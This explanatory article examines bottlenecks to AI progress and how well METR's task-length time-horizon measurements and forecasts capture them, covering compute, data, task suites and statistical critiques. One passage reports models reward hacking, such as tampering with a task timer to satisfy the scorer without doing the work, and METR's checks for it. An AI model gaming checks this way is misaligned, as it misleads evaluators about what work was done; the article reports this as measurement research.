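# Bottlenecks to AI progress and how well task-length forecasts capture them

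## What a time horizon is and what could limit AI progress

A bottleneck to AI progress is a factor whose shortage slows the improvement of AI systems even when other factors are plentiful. People most often name computing power, but also training data, skilled researchers, and certain abilities that today's training methods seem to build only slowly. Many forecasts made since 2025 instead take the measured growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and extend it into the future. A forecaster can do this without knowing anything about chip factories or the amount of text on the internet, which makes the method attractive but also leads some researchers to distrust it.

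### The time horizon

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software tasks, which take from about a second to many hours, and then tested AI systems on the same tasks. The systems completed nearly all of the short tasks and failed at most of the long ones. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. Forecasters mostly care about the doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. It was about seven months over 2019 to 2025, and has been closer to four months since 2024.

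One task in the set is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another. Whoever does the task has to infer the conversion rules from examples of the same data in both formats. This takes a skilled person 56 minutes. A system with a 50% time horizon of about an hour succeeds at roughly half of tasks of that length.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work on its own. The page adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. (An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a command line, that let it take many steps towards a goal.) A system with a one-hour horizon might finish the conversion program in a few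 minutes. Another might run all night on a task a person could do in a morning, but the extra running time would not lengthen its horizon.

Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), defines the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

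The human in the definition is someone competent but new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs to METR's code, one repair that took a regular maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to much less than a day of an established employee's work. It is also a poor guide to work outside software. METR estimates the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, at about two minutes.

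### The inputs to AI progress

By 2023 it was common to explain AI progress by compute, data and algorithms, the three inputs Henshall (2023) listed in the TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. Research labour is a fourth input, since researchers find the better algorithms.

Compute, short for computational resources, has three uses in AI. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Training the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1957, took about 700,000 calculations, while training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros). Experimental compute is used for research runs that test ideas before a final training run, and it is larger than outsiders tend to expect. Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in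 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it works on a task. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Using more inference compute can produce better answers from the same model. For example, the OpenAI models that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics produced more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to do so.

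Data is the material a model learns from. It is mostly text, images and code, and increasingly includes material that other models have generated. Training sets have grown from six examples for the Perceptron to trillions of items for current models.

Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance for less compute. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system better than people at almost all mental work.) Training compute has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year. Combining the two, effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows about twelvefold a year. The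 threefold figure is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

AI progress also depends on research labour. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. 80,000 Hours argues that steady progress requires this kind of growth, because each discovery is harder to make than the last. AI systems that do research may start to add to this labour, and so help to improve AI systems.

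Developers turn all this into capability in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they give a neural network (a web of billions of adjustable numbers) an enormous quantity of text with pieces missing. The network predicts a missing piece, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. This goes on for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Because the text already contains the answers, nobody has to mark the predictions, so pretraining can use about as much compute and data as a developer can find. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular purpose.

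Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a faulty program to repair, and the model attempts it, usually writing out its reasoning as it goes. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely, then moves on to the next problem. To do this on a large scale, developers rely on verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as calculations or programs that come with tests. The model also has to succeed sometimes, because training has nothing to reinforce if it never gets near the answer. Models before 2023 were too unreliable at each step of reasoning for the method to work well. Once it did, it also reduced the need for human text, because developers can train a model's successor on the model's own correct solutions.

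### What could hold progress back

A bottleneck limits how much is gained by speeding up the rest of the work. Suppose a software engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the week's work takes 55% as long as before, and the engineer's output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only double output, because the other half of the work, now the bottleneck, would still take as long as before.

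Proposed limits on AI progress fall into three groups, which people arguing about "the bottleneck" often conflate. The most obvious group is inputs in short supply. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Human text and the number of capable researchers are also finite. Economists use models to study how far an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

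Other limits are abilities that AI lacks or gains slowly. One is reliability, since METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Another is judgement on work with no clear test of success, such as choosing a business strategy, where reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from. A third is learning on the job, as a new employee does when absorbing a company's habits over months. Current models do not continually update themselves from experience. More compute might fix these weaknesses, or they might require a new method. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI should in principle be able to learn messy jobs, because people do so within a few decades of practice. This is a fair argument, but it does not establish when AI might do so.

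Slow adoption by organisations is another bottleneck. Medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such delays limit AI's effect on the world more than its capabilities, and they don't directly reduce time horizons. They could still slow capability progress by limiting funding, because developers need revenue to buy more chips, and investors may decline to fund larger systems if customers are slow to adopt current ones.

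### Two ways to forecast

An output-trend forecast extrapolates the past trend in the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues used this method to project that AI systems would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. An input-based forecast estimates how fast each input to AI progress can still grow and which will run short first. 80,000 Hours uses this method to argue that neither compute nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

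Anyone who extends the output trend assumes that the mix of inputs behind it will keep growing as before, or that something equally good will replace any input that falters. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, acknowledged in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the inputs "might not be durable", and likened the trend to an economic model in which competing firms put in money and compute under constraints. Those inputs are still growing fast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

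Such a trend can stay perfectly straight until an input runs out. Suppose the world's output of advanced chips grows by 20% a year, and AI companies start by buying one sixteenth of it and double their share every year. Suppose also that the time horizon rises in exact proportion to the chips they buy.

| Year | World chip output | Share going to AI | Time horizon (hours) | Horizon if the trend continued (hours) |
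|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1/16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 120 | 1/8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 144 | 1/4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 173 | 1/2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 207 | all | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| 5 | 249 | all | 39.8 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 299 | all | 47.8 | 191.1 |

For four years the horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. After that it grows by a factor of 1.2 a year. A forecaster in year 4 who had only the horizon figures would see five points on a straight line and no sign of the coming slowdown. Someone tracking the share could have said in year 2 that only two doublings were left.

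Reinforcement learning is a real example of this pattern. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training compute, so developers could scale it up much faster than their total compute. By October 2026 it used more than half, and 80,000 Hours points out that it can now grow only about as fast as the total. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted for this reason that the horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. By October 2026 the doubling time was still about four months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though the predicted period runs through 2027.

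Input-based forecasts go wrong in a different way, by overlooking what developers can use instead of a scarce input. In 2023 Henshall reported a prediction by Epoch researchers that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. Developers did come to rely less on adding human text, but the time horizon grew faster because reinforcement learning gave them another way to improve models. 80,000 Hours thinks such shifts happen because researchers can tell when a method is giving diminishing returns and look for another. The way developers divide compute can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher. Tracking only final training runs would have misled a forecaster.

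The two approaches can give quite different dates from the same historical data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) replaces the assumption of steady compute growth with OpenAI's own spending projections, which moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that compute drives algorithmic progress, so readers who expect AI systems to take over research from humans have reason to reject the later date.

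The choice matters so much because these forecasts depend far more on the rate of growth than on the current level. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect of each for o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. At the past rate, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were only half the measured one, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time became twice as long.

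## Benchmark measurements of task length since 2019

METR estimates each AI system's time horizon by fitting a curve to about a thousand of its passes and failures on tasks, then finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the estimates. Both steps depend on knowing how long people take to do the same tasks, which is harder to establish for longer tasks.

### From test runs to a doubling time

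Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three sources. A collection called HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another, RE-Bench, supplied seven difficult problems in machine-learning research, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks were new, and each is a single step of a developer's work that takes 1 to 30 seconds. Only these very short tasks make it possible to place models from before 2023 on the same scale.

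One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. A computer scores every task.

Skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience were then timed attempting most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long. Failed attempts do not affect the length, which matters because people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had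 no human times.

Each AI system attempts each task about eight times. It works through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, such as program speed, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark at human level, which on RE-Bench is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. They also give less weight to tasks from families of similar problems, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as one that stands alone.

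Success rates fall steadily as human time rises. The logarithm of human time explains about 80% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeed. For each model, Kwa and colleagues therefore fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in the brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length counts as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.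 This is an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.7 in log-odds per halving of task length, which means its odds of success roughly double each time the task length halves. Its odds are even at eight hours, about 2 to 1 at four hours, and about 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is about two hours.

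| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Real models have curves similar to the one in the example. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.5 to 0.7. On the example curve, the 99% horizon would be about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

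A model's 50% success rate at a given task length is an average over tasks that can differ a great deal in how hard they are for the model. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at how it did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

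To estimate the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. They then randomly resample the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refit the line each time. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times is the confidence interval. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon but changes the slope little, so they are more confident in the growth rate than in any particular model's horizon.

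### The record from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

The first set of measurements ran from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate made almost no difference to the trend. There were early signs that growth was speeding up. The horizon of o3 was well above the long-run trend, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but the seven leading models from 2024 and 2025 were too few to establish a new rate.

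A late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that did not work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts reviewed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its failures were on harder ones. It still suggests that much of the early growth in horizons came from models learning to recover from mistakes.

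In January 2026 METR re-measured 14 models on a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, with 73 added and 15 removed, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Some models' time horizons changed considerably.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite, in minutes (confidence interval) | Horizon on the January 2026 suite, in minutes (confidence interval) |
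|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The revised task suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised suite measures a slightly different trend.

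The two intervals overlap, but each allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170, some with corrections. With so many tasks in common, one would expect the two estimates to be closer together. The estimated doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks, and two reasonable choices produced estimates about a fifth apart.

The doubling time depends even more on the starting date. For the whole period since 2019, METR got 196 days with either suite, using the original measurements for the oldest models in both cases. On the new suite, it got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Doubling times of seven months and three months can therefore both be correct descriptions of the same chart, because they cover different periods.

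METR moved its tests to new software at the same time. When it ran the original tasks on the new software, o3's measured horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are well inside the confidence intervals, but they give an idea of how much a figure can move when the same test is set up again.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had affected its published measurements. The error was in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes.

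By the autumn, METR had built a new task suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some tests of judgement on which models still did worse than people. The main results, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

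A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. So the fast growth that began around 2024 has continued, but the update is not evidence of further acceleration. If a working week is 40 hours, a one-month horizon (167 hours) is just over two doublings away, or about seven and a half months at this rate.

### Why the newest figures are the weakest

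A task suite can only measure a model that fails a fair number of its tasks. The model's success curve crosses 50% between the tasks it usually passes and those it usually fails. If the suite has hardly any tasks that the model usually fails, the crossing point lies beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

To see how unstable this is, take the slope from the earlier example, and suppose that the nine longest tasks in a suite each take people 16 hours. A model that passes six of the nine has odds of 2 to 1, which puts its 50% horizon one doubling further out, at 32 hours. If it passes eight, its odds are 8 to 1 and its horizon is three doublings out, at 128 hours. Two more passes have multiplied the estimate by four, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show whether either figure is right. (In a real fit the shorter tasks also pull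 on the curve, so the effect is less extreme.)

Opus 4.6 had nearly reached this point in February 2026. According to Cotra's post, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Other evidence suggested that 12 hours might be too low, at least for well-specified work. AI agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, and each would take a person weeks or months. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

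Adding longer tasks fixes this problem but makes it even more expensive to measure how long tasks take people. Suppose METR wanted three successful times for one week-long task, and only about half of the attempts succeeded, as with the earlier suites. It would need six people for a week each, or about 240 hours of skilled work. That is nearly a tenth of all the human timing behind the original 170 tasks.

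METR has mostly estimated human completion times instead of measuring them. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, as Faisal reports. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were less robust.

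Errors in estimated task lengths distort the trend most when they affect short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software projects. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days they got from their own tasks using models from 2024. The lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. These estimates were too short compared with the times METR's contractors took, especially for the easiest repairs. This made the weaker models' horizons look shorter than they were, which exaggerated later growth. Estimates that were too long for the hardest tasks would also exaggerate growth, by raising the newest models' horizons. If METR's estimators have rated week-long tasks at twice their true length, the measured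 growth of the latest models' horizons includes one doubling that comes only from this error.

Models also sometimes cheat by satisfying the program that scores a task without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model might tamper with the timer in a task that rewards fast code. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review each flagged attempt and decide whether to change its score.

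When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated time horizon depended on how cheating was scored. It was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The gap is about 25-fold, or more than four and a half doublings, which amounts to a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months.

The lower figure is easier to defend as a measure of what the model did, since a model that cheats has not completed the task. It may still understate what the model could do, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. The higher figure counts cheated attempts as successes and is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. A forecaster could leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of the trend, but if stronger models cheat more often on long tasks, forecasters will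 face the same choice with each new release.

None of this makes it likely that horizons have stopped growing. The rise from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to several hours for Opus 4.5 in late 2025 is many times larger than the confidence interval for either model. It is uncertain how far the newest models' horizons exceed Opus 4.5's, and therefore whether the recent doubling time is closer to three months or five.

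### Horizons in other kinds of work

All of these measurements come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has also estimated horizons in other domains, where it found similar exponential trends but quite different horizon lengths. Across all economically valuable tasks, it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could manage day-long tasks in one field and only minute-long tasks in another.

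Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the original software suite was 122 minutes, about 60 times the two minutes METR estimated for making coffee. That gap is almost six doublings, so if horizons in both kinds of work doubled every four months, making coffee would stay about two years behind software.

A lag like this stays constant only if the growth rates are equal, and small differences add up quickly. Suppose horizons doubled every four months in software and every six months in another field that started six doublings behind. After two years, software would have gained six doublings and the other field four, widening the gap from 64-fold to 256-fold. Similar exponential trends are therefore good evidence that progress extends beyond software, but they do not establish when other kinds of work will reach a given horizon.

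## Statistical checks on the task-length scale

A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend assumes that each doubling of task length requires about the same amount of AI progress. If going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks required ten times as much improvement as going from one hour to two, the trend would slow even if AI kept improving at the same rate. Whether the assumption holds depends on how closely human working time tracks difficulty for AI, and on how accurate METR's human times are. METR and several outside researchers checked both in 2026.

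### Difficulty for AI and human time

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to work out how able pupils are and how hard questions are at the same time. A question that strong pupils get wrong is probably hard, and a pupil who answers hard questions correctly is probably able. Here the AI systems are the pupils and the tasks are the questions:

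log-odds of success = ability of the AI system − β × difficulty of the task

The number β is the same for every AI system. Nguyen and Fithian related difficulty to human time using a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, and required only that it never slope downwards. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI system, but this did not improve predictions. A single curve fitted to all 26 systems has much more data for each of its sections.

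The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. On average, a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The spline models beat the straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the spline and straight-line models give nearly the same success curves.

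A model that crosses the flat stretch can appear to make a sudden leap. The best models crossed it between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the end of 2024, when o1's was 39 minutes. METR's chart exaggerates this leap less than one might expect, because METR's fit uses each system's results across the whole range of tasks, and the flat stretch is a small part of that range. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their ability scores on a suitable scale, the scores almost coincided with METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996) and matched them better than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did.

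Equal steps up METR's chart represent roughly equal gains in ability on these tasks, but the minutes on the axis are unreliable for mid-range models. The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since o1, because that growth occurred above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

The time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard. If an AI system's repeated attempts at a task were independent and succeeded at the rate the straight-line model predicts, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. METR's figure describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but unusually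 hard tasks lower the overall success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss estimates that correcting for this changes timelines by no more than about a year, because the correction lowers the whole trend without changing its slope.

### Errors in the human times

The other worry is that the human times may be unreliable. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR had only about three successful timings per task in HCAST, its main task collection. METR recruited the testers mostly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and unrepresentative to show how long the tasks take people in general.

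Witkin also objects to how METR paid the testers. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest to succeed. Suppose a tester earns $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, and the speed bonus is worth $320. Working an extra hour brings in $80, so the tester can expect to earn more by working slowly unless that hour cuts the chance of winning the speed bonus by more than 25 percentage points. METR asked testers to work as quickly as possible, and nobody has measured how much the pay scheme slowed them down.

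The evidence is better that the testers spent time on things an experienced employee would not need to do. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's engineers repaired METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers did.

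METR accepts that its task times are probably longer than an expert with the relevant background would need. The AI systems also lack that background, so comparing them with human newcomers is reasonably fair.

Errors like these affect the doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. Witkin thinks they probably do, since specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose specialists would need 5 minutes for a 10-minute task and 2 hours for an 8-hour task. The two tasks would then be 4.6 doublings apart instead of 5.6, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would really be about 160 days.

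Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, argued that even errors that grow with task length would not change the long-run doubling time much, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. Random errors in the human times also made little difference when METR simulated them. But Kwa passed on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently misjudged the length of its longer tasks, most of which have no human timings, it may also have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

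ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% and widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. The horizons were much more sensitive to systematic error. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical workers by about as much as one tester differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress when horizons double every four months.

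| Change in how the human times are treated | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary average of several times, not the geometric mean | Average human times rise by about 25% | METR |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Treat every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task | Recent models' horizons fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Correct for random error in the human times | Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by roughly 25–40% | METR |
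| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between testers | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

Failed attempts matter because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. Kwa defends excluding them on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Alexander Barry, writing for METR (2026), corrected the horizons for random error in task lengths. Barry found that 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Barry added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.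 This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the correction would make the most recent growth look slightly slower. Barry considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

METR may have assigned its stronger testers to its harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias because METR has not published the necessary data. If the people who timed the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the 10-minute ones, the true doubling time would be about 111 days instead of 131. Witkin expects an error in the opposite direction, and both could be present.

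The doubling time is much less stable when the definition of the horizon changes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers, who often failed at long tasks. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Some of the difference comes from the definition itself. As an AI system's success curve approaches the human curve, the point where they cross moves rapidly towards longer tasks, and once AI is more reliable at every length, the curves no longer cross.

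### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even with perfect human times, a test could show that one AI system is more capable than another but not how much more, because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A thermometer has equal intervals, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30.

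METR's logarithmic chart looks much the same when Lewis plots the share of tasks each model completes instead of its time horizon. Each extra 6% of tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the score become exponential growth in hours. Lewis suggests that the exponential arises because the time people need grows enormously with difficulty. Someone who has memorised the times tables answers much faster than a child who has to calculate, but might need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral exam. Yet few people would call a doctoral student thousands of times better at maths.

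Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a single upgrade would count as a bigger advance than all previous AI progress. A logarithmic scale avoids this, but treating equal ratios of time as equal amounts of progress is still a choice.

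On ability scales like Nguyen and Fithian's, each step changes the log-odds of success by the same amount, so the steps are equal in that sense. Lewis calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing" because it measures success on test questions, not capability in general. This is a good reason not to call a model with twice the horizon twice as capable. It is a weaker objection to forecasting the horizon itself, because the forecast only requires the trend to continue in the horizon's own units.

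Lewis also offers an explanation for the apparent speed-up in 2024, and this one does threaten forecasts. METR's suite combines single-step tasks with the longer HCAST tasks, and progress appears to accelerate at about the point where models move from one set to the other. Suppose a long task requires 20 steps to succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. The same improvement barely changes the score on single-step tasks but more than doubles it on long ones, so steady progress could look like acceleration.

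This could also explain a strange result in Barry's analysis. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis thinks the original fit averaged over two sets of tasks that need curves with different slopes.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in several other measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Lewis replies that the index may have the same flaw, because many new reasoning benchmarks entered it at around the same time, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

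In METR's earlier work, Barry found that dropping the single-step tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%, so these tasks have little influence on recent figures. But according to Kwa, the error bars become very wide without them, which makes it hard to tell whether growth before 2024 was slower. Lewis's explanation therefore casts doubt on the size of the 2024 speed-up more than on the doubling time of about four months since then, which METR measured mostly on longer tasks.

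### Forecasts the scale can support

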